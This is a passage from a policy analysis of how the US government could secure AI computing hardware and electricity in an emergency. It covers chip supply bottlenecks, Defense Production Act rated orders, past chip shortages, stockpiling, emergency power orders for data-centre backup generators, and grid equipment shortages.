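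A cheaper option is to reserve compute through a financial market. The 2025 action plan supports such a market, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities (ETO AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). A forward contract sets a price now for delivery later. An agency could use one to secure a cluster for a particular month, and the provider could plan its other customers' training runs around it. Because emergencies are unpredictable, the agency would have to keep renewing such contracts or pay for the right to call on a cluster at short notice. Under the second arrangement, the provider would rent that cluster only to customers who had agreed to be interrupted, probably at a discount.

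## How far can chip production be redirected or increased?

Once a government has claimed the machines already running, it needs new chips to get more compute, and in December 2026 every large buyer wants those too. At the ground-breaking of TSMC's fifth Arizona factory on 4 December, chief executive C.C. Wei told his customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." Mint's *'No more wafers'* reports that he was joking, but Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, came on stage a few minutes later and asked him for more.

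The US government could probably redirect finished and half-finished accelerators within weeks if an American company controlled them. Raising total output would take most of a year at best, because nearly every step of production has its own queue and most of the factories are in countries where US orders have no force.

### The longest queue

| Step | Main producers | Time for one batch | Time to add capacity |
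|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, far ahead of Samsung and Intel | 3–4 months | About 4 years for a new factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 6 months | Several years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, then ASE, Amkor and Intel | 1–2 months with testing | 7–9 months or more for tools |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography tools | ASML | A year or more per machine | Several years |
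| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell | 3–6 weeks | Months |

The batch times are rough industry norms and vary by product.

TSMC makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge chips. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple hold most of its advanced capacity. *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層* (三立新聞網, 2026) reports that in Arizona, TSMC's C.C. Wei blamed late equipment deliveries from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research. TSMC had also underestimated how much equipment it would need, and by July its expected purchases had reached 1.9 times its original estimate.

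Packaging was the tightest step for several years, but TSMC is expanding it quickly. Its main packaging process, CoWoS, joins processors and HBM on a shared base. Capacity is over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Testing may hold back this expansion. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper, and the new Rubin chips could take seven times as long.

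The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need an average of about 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*. Capacity will average almost exactly that if it rises steadily from the 130,000 wafers a month that analysts expect at the end of 2026 to TSMC's target. Packaging would then meet demand but leave almost no spare capacity for an emergency.

Memory is in shorter supply. CNews reports that Samsung has already sold all the HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that it will make in 2027. It also reports that SK Hynix estimates demand for HBM at about twice the supply. According to CNews, SK Hynix's output is practically sold out until 2029, but Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports long-term agreements for more than half of the company's planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. On either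 account, HBM is probably the main bottleneck for 2027, followed closely by leading-edge wafers.

Server assembly has no comparable shortage, since builders mostly wait for parts. The combined delays lead to long waits for new orders. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports waits of 26 to 40 weeks for Nvidia's B300, the top Blackwell chip, and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300 racks, which combine the same generation of chip with Nvidia's own CPUs. Existing orders are mostly arriving on time.

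### Why a rating stops at the border

The priorities regulation covers every company physically located in the United States, whoever owns it, according to *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the system. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary must therefore accept a rated order for the chips it makes there. TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands can decline, as can an American company's subsidiary abroad.

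American courts can punish a supplier in Texas for refusing a rated order, and section 707 protects the supplier from claims by customers whose contracts it breaks to comply. Neither applies to a Korean memory maker, which could face a claim for damages under foreign law if it broke a contract with a Japanese customer to meet a Pentagon request. BIS warns that an American company's foreign subsidiary would also lack section 707 protection if it chose to fill a rated order.

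The US government can still ask foreign companies for supplies. The Defense Department helps buyers get them from companies in the 17 countries with which it has security-of-supply arrangements, and the Bureau of Industry and Security handles requests in Canada. The 17 include South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so American officials have an established route to SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML. Taiwan, which matters most for chip production, has no such arrangement.

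A rated order could require TSMC Arizona to make Nvidia's processors before Apple's, but not to package them, because TSMC doesn't package chips there.

US officials have some indirect influence over Taiwanese production. Nvidia is bound by American law, and it chooses which of its designs TSMC makes with the capacity Nvidia has reserved. BIS can also authorise a foreign company to place rated orders with American suppliers if this serves US national defence, so Washington could offer TSMC earlier delivery of tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research in exchange for wafers. This would speed up delivery only of American tools, and the new capacity would still take months to produce anything.

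### A rated order placed today

Suppose the Defense Department placed a rated order with Nvidia on 7 December 2026 for servers containing 20,000 Blackwell accelerators. The DIGITIMES forecast implies roughly ten accelerators per packaging wafer, so the order would need about 2,000 wafers, or 2% of one month's CoWoS capacity.

Nvidia could start new chips for the order, or it could divert servers that it was about to deliver to someone else.

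| Stage | New chips (weeks) | Diverted servers (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the order | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Print the processors | 12–16 | Done |
| Package and test | 4–8 | Done |
| Build and test the servers | 3–6 | Done |
| Ship | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Install and connect | 4–12 | 4–12 |
| Total | 26–47 | 7–17 |

These estimates use typical times for each stage, and nobody has published a trial of the whole sequence. On these estimates, new chips would be running between early June and the start of November 2027, and diverted servers between late January and early April. The first column assumes that Nvidia already has the HBM. Making memory from scratch would take longer than making the processors, and the rating would not bind SK Hynix or Samsung.

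Making new chips takes 22 to 35 weeks before installation, only about a month less than the ordinary wait for a B300. A government priority rating would move the order to the front of Nvidia's queue, but factories would still need the same time to make each wafer. Almost all the time saved by a rated order would therefore come from taking chips that another customer expected to receive.

BIS explains that, under the regulation, a supplier must put rated orders first "even if this requires the diversion of items being processed or ready for delivery". The supplier has to divert items only when it cannot otherwise meet the rated order's delivery date. It may then use a rating to replace the stock it used, if it orders within 90 days, but this helps only when the replacement comes from an American supplier.

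Officials would have to address the order to whoever held the goods. Nvidia often sells its chips to a server maker, which sells the finished machine to a cloud company. If Dell had the servers in Texas, an order to Nvidia would be too late. If a Taiwanese manufacturer had them in Taiwan, Washington could reach Nvidia and the cloud company, but both might be unable to release the servers quickly.

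Installation time depends on having a building with enough power and cooling, which the displaced customer has usually prepared. It would often be faster for the government to let the servers go to that customer and rent them there, because this avoids most of the installation delay. The main task would then be negotiating contracts rather than managing logistics.

Diversion works well for orders of tens of thousands of accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* estimates that $20 billion of Rubin racks would contain between 183,500 and 286,100 GPUs. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October, so 20,000 GPUs in Rubin racks would account for at most about 2% of that revenue. An order for a million would take most of a quarter's deliveries from companies that had already built data centres for the chips.

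### What American plants can make

In late 2026, plants in the United States can do the first and last steps of making an advanced accelerator, but not all the steps in between. TSMC's first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024. In July it produced some of the first American-made processors for Nvidia's GB300, which were then flown to Taiwan for packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). Contract manufacturers in Texas can build the finished parts into servers.

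The missing steps are making HBM and packaging Nvidia's chips in high volume. Micron is American, but it makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, using a process called EMIB that embeds small silicon bridges in the base instead of using one large slab. Amazon plans to use a version of it for some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求*, analysts expect Intel's capacity that year to equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month, less than a tenth of TSMC's target.

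Companies are building plants to fill these gaps, but most will open after 2027.

| Plant | What it will add | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (second factory) | 3-nanometre wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| GlobalFoundries, New York | Silicon bases for CoWoS packages | First half of 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM stacking and packaging | 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona (phase 2) | Packaging and testing | End of 2029 |
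| TSMC, Arizona (third factory) | 2-nanometre wafers | By the end of the decade |

Money can speed these projects up a little. Nvidia is paying Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging in Arizona (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). But TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and did not reach volume production there until late 2024. The federal government agreed to give the site up to $6.6 billion in subsidies and up to $5 billion in loans (IBTimes UK, *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*, 2026), though it finalised the award only in November 2024. If a president used Title III to start a factory at the beginning of a war, it would probably not produce any chips for several years.

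### If Taiwan were cut off

A blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply of most new accelerators within weeks. DIGITIMES forecasts that the world will ship 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them, mostly in Taiwan. Other companies would package the remaining 3.7 million or so, but a blockade would likely stop some of those too, because many would contain processors made in TSMC's Taiwanese factories.

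TSMC Arizona could keep making processors until it ran short of supplies from Taiwan, but those processors would be difficult to use. The silicon base of a CoWoS package is specific to one accelerator design, as Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains, so Nvidia couldn't simply send its Arizona wafers to Intel for packaging. Engineers would have to redesign and test the package, which would probably take at least several months even if a government paid for everything.

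Samsung and Intel could make new processors, and CNews reports that Samsung's 4-nanometre process already has large American AI customers. Moving an Nvidia design from TSMC to either company would take much more work than changing its packaging, because engineers would have to redo much of the chip's physical layout. A reasonable guess is that the move would take more than a year.

A blockade would also shift the bottleneck from memory to packaging. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their HBM in South Korea, so they could soon have more of it than the remaining packaging plants could use. A government that had spent the months before the blockade securing memory would have been better off securing finished accelerators.

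US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the Arizona ceremony that the United States had made under 2% of the leading-edge chips it used, and that this share would rise to 40% and then 50%. Mint reported no date for either increase. Until US packaging and HBM production also increase, a higher share of wafers would not mean an equal share of working accelerators.

### The car-chip shortage of 2021

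Governments have tried to redirect foreign chip production before. When the pandemic closed car factories in spring 2020, carmakers cancelled their chip orders, and chip factories gave the capacity to makers of laptops, phones and game consoles. Car sales recovered faster than expected, and by January 2021 Volkswagen, Ford, Honda and others were cutting production because they were short of simple control chips.

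In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, to ask for help with the shortage of car chips. American, Japanese and EU officials made similar requests. Wang met the chip companies on 27 January, and TSMC agreed to give car chips priority if it could increase its output. No government used legal powers to compel it. Car chips had brought in only about 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020, so prioritising them cost the company little.

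The appeals seem to have worked, but slowly. TSMC raised its output of microcontrollers, the chips carmakers lacked most, by about 60% in 2021. But Mark Liu, then its chairman, said in a television interview that spring that the car-chip supply chain took seven to eight months from end to end. Meanwhile, a winter storm closed chip plants in Texas, a fire damaged a factory at the Japanese company Renesas, and COVID-19 outbreaks closed packaging plants in Malaysia. The Malaysian closures held up chips that factories elsewhere had already printed, and losing Taiwanese packaging would do the same today.

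The US government concentrated on gathering information. In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked companies along the chip supply chain for data on their inventories, orders and sales by 8 November. The request was voluntary, though Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that she had other tools if companies didn't answer. More than 150 responded. TSMC said it had withheld data on individual customers.

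The department published its findings in January 2022. Chip buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. Median demand was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, and most chip factories were running at 90% of capacity or more. The department concluded that the main problem was a lack of factory capacity, which collecting data could not fix.

S&P Global later estimated that the shortage reduced global car production by more than 9.5 million in 2021 and about 3 million in 2022. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated lost sales in 2021 at $210 billion. Average delivery times for chips rose from about 14 weeks at the start of 2021, when ministers made their appeals, to about 27 weeks in spring 2022, according to the investment firm Susquehanna.

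Without the appeals, the losses might have been larger by an unknown amount. But the appeals give only limited reason to think governments could secure accelerators the same way. In 2021 governments asked TSMC to prioritise a product that made up a small share of its sales. In an AI emergency they would be asking it to delay orders from Nvidia, Apple or Google, when AI and other high-performance chips bring in more than half of its revenue. Taiwan's own government might also want the chips.

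### The memory shortage of 2026

The present shortage, by contrast, arose because AI data centres are taking memory that other industries need. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses about four times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026), and the three big memory manufacturers have moved production towards it.

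Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts forecast a further 58–63% rise in the second, which would roughly triple the price in six months. A 32-gigabyte desktop memory kit cost about $392 in August, up from $110–140 a year earlier. Samsung expects global smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% this year.

A government that directed more memory to accelerators would leave even less for other products. Each Rubin GPU carries up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which takes about as much wafer area as the memory in 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. An order for 20,000 Rubin GPUs would displace the memory for about 1.4 million laptops.

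In June a coalition of companies outside the AI industry urged the Trump administration to act, warning of higher prices for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). On 1 July SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposing intervention in prices or production, which it said would prolong the shortage. It asked instead for tax breaks for American factories and tax relief for people buying phones and laptops, according to Inshe TV's summary of a Bloomberg report.

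SEMI has a financial interest in this argument, since its members include Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and Samsung's operating profit rose 783% in a year. The argument still has some merit against price controls, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, and a cap would weaken that incentive without adding any chips. It applies less to priority orders, which change who gets the memory but mostly don't affect prices. SEMI expects capacity to grow by about 19% a year, too slowly to meet demand in either case.

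No government appears to have publicly ordered that scarce memory go to particular buyers. The US administration has mostly argued about imports. Apple asked for approval to buy memory from two Chinese companies on a Pentagon blacklist. Lutnick said the administration opposed the purchases, but no rule prevented them, according to *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

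US policy on accelerators has come closer to favouring domestic buyers. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, an older Hopper chip, to China in return for a share of the sales. The Commerce Department's licensing rule, published the following month, requires exporters to show that American customers have enough supply and that the exports won't delay their orders. It also caps the volume of a product sent to China at half the volume the company sells in the United States. Congress had considered a broader rule, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it as part of its defence bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out.

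The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* reports that four Democratic lawmakers are now questioning how the department oversees these exports. Stopping the sales would free few chips for American users, because the Hopper products Nvidia shipped to China in the quarter to October brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Under an export ban, Nvidia could still sell the chips to whichever other customer pays most, so officials who wanted them for a hospital or the army would still need a rated order.

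### Stockpiling chips

A government could avoid the queue by buying accelerators before it needed them. It could use rated orders for this, since *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules counts stockpiling as national defence.

Toyota's stock of chips protected it for several months of the 2021 shortage. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it had required suppliers to hold two to six months' supply, and in early 2021 it kept its factories running while competitors closed theirs. But the shortage outlasted the stock, and by September Toyota too had to cut planned global production by 40%.

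Newer models supersede accelerators much faster than they do car chips. Nvidia began shipping Rubin racks in August, and they made up nearly a fifth of its data-centre sales for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Most of Dell's new AI server orders are already for Rubin (Ehsan, 2026, *Most of Dell's New AI Server Orders Are Now for Nvidia's Vera*). If the world's compute continues to grow 2.5-fold a year, a stockpile equal to 1% of it today would equal 0.4% after one year and about 0.06% after three.

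Older chips can remain useful long after that. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, which first shipped in 2022, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Kress was speaking to investors and had reason to stress the best cases, and rents could fall if supply catches up. But a four-year-old chip would still help to screen drugs or run a medium-sized model, even if a laboratory training the largest models no longer wanted it.

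How fast a chip stockpile becomes obsolete depends on the emergency. In a race with a rival that could still buy new chips, the stockpile would lose most of its value within two years. If Taiwan were cut off, nearly everyone would stop receiving new chips, and the stockpile would keep its share of the world's compute for as long as the hardware worked.

Stockpiling accelerators is expensive. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100-class chips would cost $3 billion. Spread over four years, that is $750 million a year for idle chips, which is the most the Defense Production Act's fund may carry over from one year to the next. The chips would also need servers, network equipment and a powered building before they could be used.

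Government purchases of memory chips during the current shortage would make other buyers wait longer. It would make more sense to buy during a glut. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that the shortage could lead to overcapacity. Buying then would cost less and would give manufacturers some reason to keep building factories.

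A stockpile would age less if it were rotated. The government could pay Nvidia or a server maker to keep, say, two months' worth of extra finished servers in the United States, sell the oldest to ordinary customers each month and replace them with new ones. The government would then always have access to recent hardware, and the manufacturer would recover most of the cost from the sales. The government could also use a rated order to obtain the servers when an emergency began, which a contract for future production in Taiwan would not guarantee.

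## Where would the electricity come from?

New accelerators need a building with enough power, and adding power usually takes longer than making chips. In the first weeks of an emergency, the government would therefore depend on data centres that already have a grid connection. It might want to keep them running through a power shortage, or make them use less electricity so that homes, hospitals and factories have more. Emergency orders can take effect within hours, while new power lines, transformers and gas turbines take years.

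### Section 202(c) and the idle generators

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the fastest federal power over electricity. Congress enacted it in 1935 with wartime shortages in mind. It lets the energy secretary require whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity will best meet an emergency. The secretary can use it when the United States is at war, but in peacetime must first determine that there is an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, power stations or fuel.

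For decades officials used the section sparingly, mostly to keep power stations running through storms. In December 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested using it to run backup generators, complaining that 35 GW of them were "just sitting there" (Wittenberg, 2026, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*).

Large data centres keep backup generators, mostly diesel, in case the grid fails. Switching to them during a shortage reduces demand on the grid while the computers keep working, whereas curtailment reduces demand by stopping the computers.

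The 35 GW figure probably overstates the possible relief. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) can relieve the grid by only 100 MW, however many generators it has, unless it can also export power. Many sites install spare generators in case one fails. Sites also tend to store at most a few days' fuel, and a site already running on its backup has no further backup if that breaks down.

### One order, from request to expiry

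Winter Storm Fern reached much of the central and eastern United States in late January 2026. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, asked for an order covering backup generators and received it the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 January | Wright writes to grid operators about using backup generators |
| 26 January | PJM applies, and Wright signs the order at 6.58 pm |
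| 27 January | PJM drafts an emergency procedure |
| 29 January | PJM explains the procedure to data centres, and the department extends the order |
| 2 February | The order expires |
| 4 February | The department grants a request for rehearing |

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* let the grid operator PJM direct backup generators at data centres and other large sites to run, but only just before or during a level 3 energy emergency alert. At level 3, the highest of three levels, grid operators are about to cut off ordinary customers or have already begun.

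The order exempted generators that served a critical need, including those at hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants and defence sites. It required PJM to report any use within a day and allowed owners to seek to recover their costs. A data centre working on a government emergency might have claimed the exemption for "other similar facilities". PJM treated such questions as depending on the facts of each site, so a company would benefit from settling its status before a storm.

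PJM would have to go through other companies to get data centres' generators switched on. Under its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), PJM would first use every available power station, call on customers paid to reduce demand and appeal to the public. It would then tell the companies that own the high-voltage lines how much relief it needed. They would contact local utilities, whose account managers would contact the data centres. In a shortage of generating capacity, PJM would warn of imminent blackouts only after the line owners reported that they had tried to reach the data centres.

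This chain could be too slow. PJM warned data centres that levels 2 and 3 can follow quickly once it has called on the customers paid to cut demand, and asked them to watch its alerts themselves.

Demand stayed below critical levels, and neither PJM nor ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, asked data centres to start their generators during the storm or immediately afterwards, according to Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power*. The order expired at 11.59 pm on 2 February.

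### The other orders of that winter, and since

ERCOT had received the first order of this kind two days before PJM. In its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026), ERCOT forecast demand of about 84,000 MW for the Monday morning, above the winter record of 80,560 MW. It asked for authority to give orders to customers that the Energy Department would identify as having generators, which suggests that ERCOT had no complete list of them. The department issued the order that day and amended it the next. The amended version let generators exceed federal environmental permit limits (ERCOT, 2026). It lapsed on 27 January.

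Duke Energy, a utility in the south-east, received a similar order on 26 January, Wittenberg reports. Florida followed in February with three emergency orders during a cold spell. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generation ran then, though it is unclear whether any of it was at data centres. The orders of winter 2025–26 show that the government can gain authority over data-centre generators within a day, but not how many of them would start when called.

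During a heat wave, the Department of Energy issued PJM another order on 30 June authorising the use of backup generators. PJM forecast a peak of about 162,860 MW for 2 July, and conditions that evening "nearly compelled" it to use the generators, according to the department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended the authority to 7 July.

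PJM received similar orders in May, mid-July and October, and the grid operator for the central plains received one in late July. The October order, number 50 of the year, came in mild weather. Unusual warmth had coincided with power stations shutting down for maintenance, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. Officials now treat data-centre generators as a regular part of the emergency reserve, though operators have barely tested them.

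The main objection to running the diesel generators is their exhaust. Wittenberg notes that the January orders put grid reliability ahead of air-pollution rules and could expose people living near data centres to dangerous emissions. The harm would be small if the generators ran for a few evening hours each year, but much larger if a shortage kept hundreds running for weeks in places such as northern Virginia, where data centres are clustered.

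### How long can an emergency last?

A federal appeals court has since narrowed the Energy Department's power under section 202(c). The department had used it in May 2025 to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open just before the plant was due to close. Michigan regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved the closure and the replacement supply. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the department on 11 September 2026 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

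The judges held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that the risk must call for immediate action by the department rather than the states. States decide which power stations to build and close, and section 202(c) is a temporary exception.

The Department of Energy has issued more than 40 orders and extensions since May 2025 to delay plant closures, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's ruling against the department exposes those orders to challenge. Seven plants were running under such orders when the court ruled. Keeping the Campbell plant open had cost $259 million, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*, and its owner wants customers in 11 states to pay.

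The storm orders look safe under this test because they lasted a few days, the grid operators had asked for them, and blackouts were a real possibility. An order to keep a coal plant open for two years because data centres need more power would probably fail. Section 202(c) can therefore help a government through a short emergency but cannot support a long expansion of compute.

The Act lists war as a separate trigger, so if the United States joined a war over Taiwan, the secretary could probably order generation without first proving a shortage. Lawyers would still argue over whether an undeclared war counted.

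### Moving work and switching it off

A company with data centres in several regions can move some work, mainly batch jobs, out of a region that is short of power. But bad weather can affect several regions at once. The Texas and PJM emergency orders overlapped on 26 and 27 January, so moving work from Virginia to Texas on those days would have added load to another grid under an emergency order.

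Curtailment is more dependable, and the computing lost is easy to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that running 20 million H100-equivalents takes 30 GW, or about 1.5 kW each, including cooling and networks. At that rate, cutting 1 GW for four hours would switch off about 670,000 of them and lose 2.7 million accelerator-hours, equal to about eight minutes' output from all the AI chips running at the end of 2025.

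On IFP's figures, the idle hardware would cost its owners about $3.4 million, or roughly $850 for each megawatt-hour saved. That is many times the usual wholesale price of electricity, but much less than most estimates of what a blackout costs the people it affects, which run to several thousand dollars per megawatt-hour. So it makes sense to curtail AI training before cutting power to households, provided someone has the authority to order it.

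PJM tried to obtain that authority by proposing to let large users connect without bringing new generating capacity if they agreed to be curtailed before an emergency. On 9 October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, rejected the plan. T&D World reports that FERC thought it would intrude on the states' control of retail service, because it appeared to dictate which retail customers would lose power. FERC did approve a registry of users of 50 MW or more, which will record where they are and when their demand will grow. PJM could use the registry to contact these users in an emergency, but the registry would not give it the authority to order them to switch off.

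### Texas's rules for large users

Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law that gives the grid operator, ERCOT, authority to disconnect data centres during grid emergencies. The law is aimed mainly at new users of 75 MW or more. They must install equipment that lets ERCOT cut them off and must disclose their backup generators, which ERCOT can direct them to use once it has run out of ordinary market measures.

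In an early case in July 2026, state regulators set conditions for a data centre that wanted to take power from a generator beside it. To connect, it must be able to shed its entire load within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary, according to Utility Dive. The regulators also barred it from earning money for that flexibility through related programmes that pay users to cut demand.

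Thirty minutes is long enough to save a training run's progress, since the checkpoint on Lablup's cluster took about half a minute. A live service would have to move elsewhere within that time, or its users would lose access.

Texas can do this because most of the state has its own grid, with only weak links to its neighbours. FERC has little authority over the Texas market, so the state commission oversees both wholesale and retail. In PJM's region, FERC oversees the wholesale market, while 13 states and Washington, DC, oversee retail service. The Texas rules will soon matter a great deal. ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that in May 2026 users were seeking connections for about 438 GW, about 89% of it for data centres. This is more than five times the state's record winter demand, though developers will surely never build most of it.

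Japan used a blunter rule after the 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima nuclear accident. That summer the government ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their weekday peak demand by 15% from the previous year, with fines for wilful violations. It eased the target for hospitals and some other essential users. A uniform percentage is quick to announce and fairly easy to check, but factories that can't shift work to Sunday have to make the same cut as those that can.

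### Generating power on site

Some companies no longer want to wait for the grid. In 2024 SpaceXAI ran part of its Colossus site in Memphis on mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Turbines on trailers can start generating within months if a company can find them and the site has a gas pipeline. They burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large power station, and a cold spell that cuts gas supplies can stop them.

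Another option is to put a data centre beside an existing power station, which can shorten the wait for power lines. In December 2025 FERC ordered new rules for such sites in PJM's region, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order on Data Center Co-Location in PJM Region*. Electricity that goes straight to the data centre is no longer available to everyone else, so this arrangement adds to the total supply only if the power station is new.

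### The Defense Production Act and energy in 2026

President Trump's administration has also turned to the Defense Production Act. On 13 March 2026 the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) amended the 2012 order that divides the Act's powers among departments. The Commerce Department had held certain Title I powers for maximising domestic energy supply. The Energy Department can now use them directly too, according to Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026). In September another White House order amended the 2012 order's clause naming the energy secretary.

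In an emergency, officials could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to put an order for transformers first in a factory's queue, or to make a manufacturer fill American orders before foreign ones. In January 2001 the Clinton and Bush administrations used it to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy.

On 20 April President Trump signed five determinations under section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to pay for more production. They cover grid equipment, natural gas, coal, petroleum and a broad category of "large-scale energy" infrastructure. The grid determination described American capacity to make transformers, substations and high-voltage parts as "dangerously limited". The large-scale energy determination also covers land purchases, permits and early-stage financing, according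 to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*.

They came without any money. Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* identified three possible sources:

- **The $1 billion that Congress appropriated in July 2025.** The Defense Department may already have committed some of it to its deal with MP Materials.
- **The Pentagon's request for the 2027 fiscal year.** About $30 billion of it would need a separate budget reconciliation law.
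- **A 2026 appropriation of $375 million for making transformers and other grid parts.** It is not Defense Production Act money, so the Energy Department could use it only to support work under the determinations.

The spending so far has been modest. Besides making the awards that Roll Call described, the Energy Department announced on 8 October that it intended to spend Defense Production Act money on more transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). Virginia has more data centres than any other state. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the department is using the Act's funds as a Biden-era infrastructure grant runs out, so some of this money replaces older spending.

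The department opened the first $237 million of the $375 million to applicants on 30 October. According to Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026), full applications are due in February 2027, and the department expects to make awards that September. Up to $50 million will go to repairing and reusing old equipment, in projects lasting up to two years. The other $187 million will help suppliers scale up domestic production of materials such as electrical steel and copper windings, in projects that could run for four years, until about September 2031.

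No equipment or power line paid for under the April determinations appears to be in service yet, which is unsurprising after less than eight months. But it means a president who signed similar determinations at the start of a war should not expect extra electricity from them in the war's first years.

### Transformers and turbines

A data centre needs transformers to bring high-voltage electricity down to a level its equipment can use, and a new power station needs them to send out the power it generates. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in 2025 the average wait in industry surveys was about two and a half years for a large power transformer and closer to three years for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Buyers of the largest gas turbines were hearing of waits of five years or more, though smaller turbines and gas engines were available sooner. These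 waits may have changed since.

A rated order would help more with turbines than with transformers. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, builds them in South Carolina, so the government could move a military or emergency project ahead of utilities in the company's queue. But the United States imports about four-fifths of its large power transformers, and foreign factories don't have to accept rated orders.

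Refurbishing retired transformers may be the best use of a small budget, because it can be faster and cheaper than ordering new ones. A shared stock of spares would also help, although large transformers are often designed for one substation and may not fit another.

The government may soon restrict some imports as well. On 26 August President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, which declares a national emergency over foreign equipment on the high-voltage grid. The National Law Review (2026) explains that if equipment has links to certain foreign entities and poses a security risk, the Energy Department can now ban its purchase, attach conditions to the purchase, or require owners to monitor or isolate the equipment.

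The equipment potentially covered includes large transformers, circuit breakers, grid batteries, backup generators and the batteries that keep critical computers running for the first seconds of a power cut. A data centre needs nearly all of these.

The order does not ban foreign equipment outright, and it mostly exempts purchases made before 26 August. The department took comments until 9 October and had not decided which equipment to cover. For now, the order's main effect is probably uncertainty. A utility choosing between a Chinese transformer that could arrive in a year and a Korean one that would take three may wait for the rules or pay more for the safer choice.

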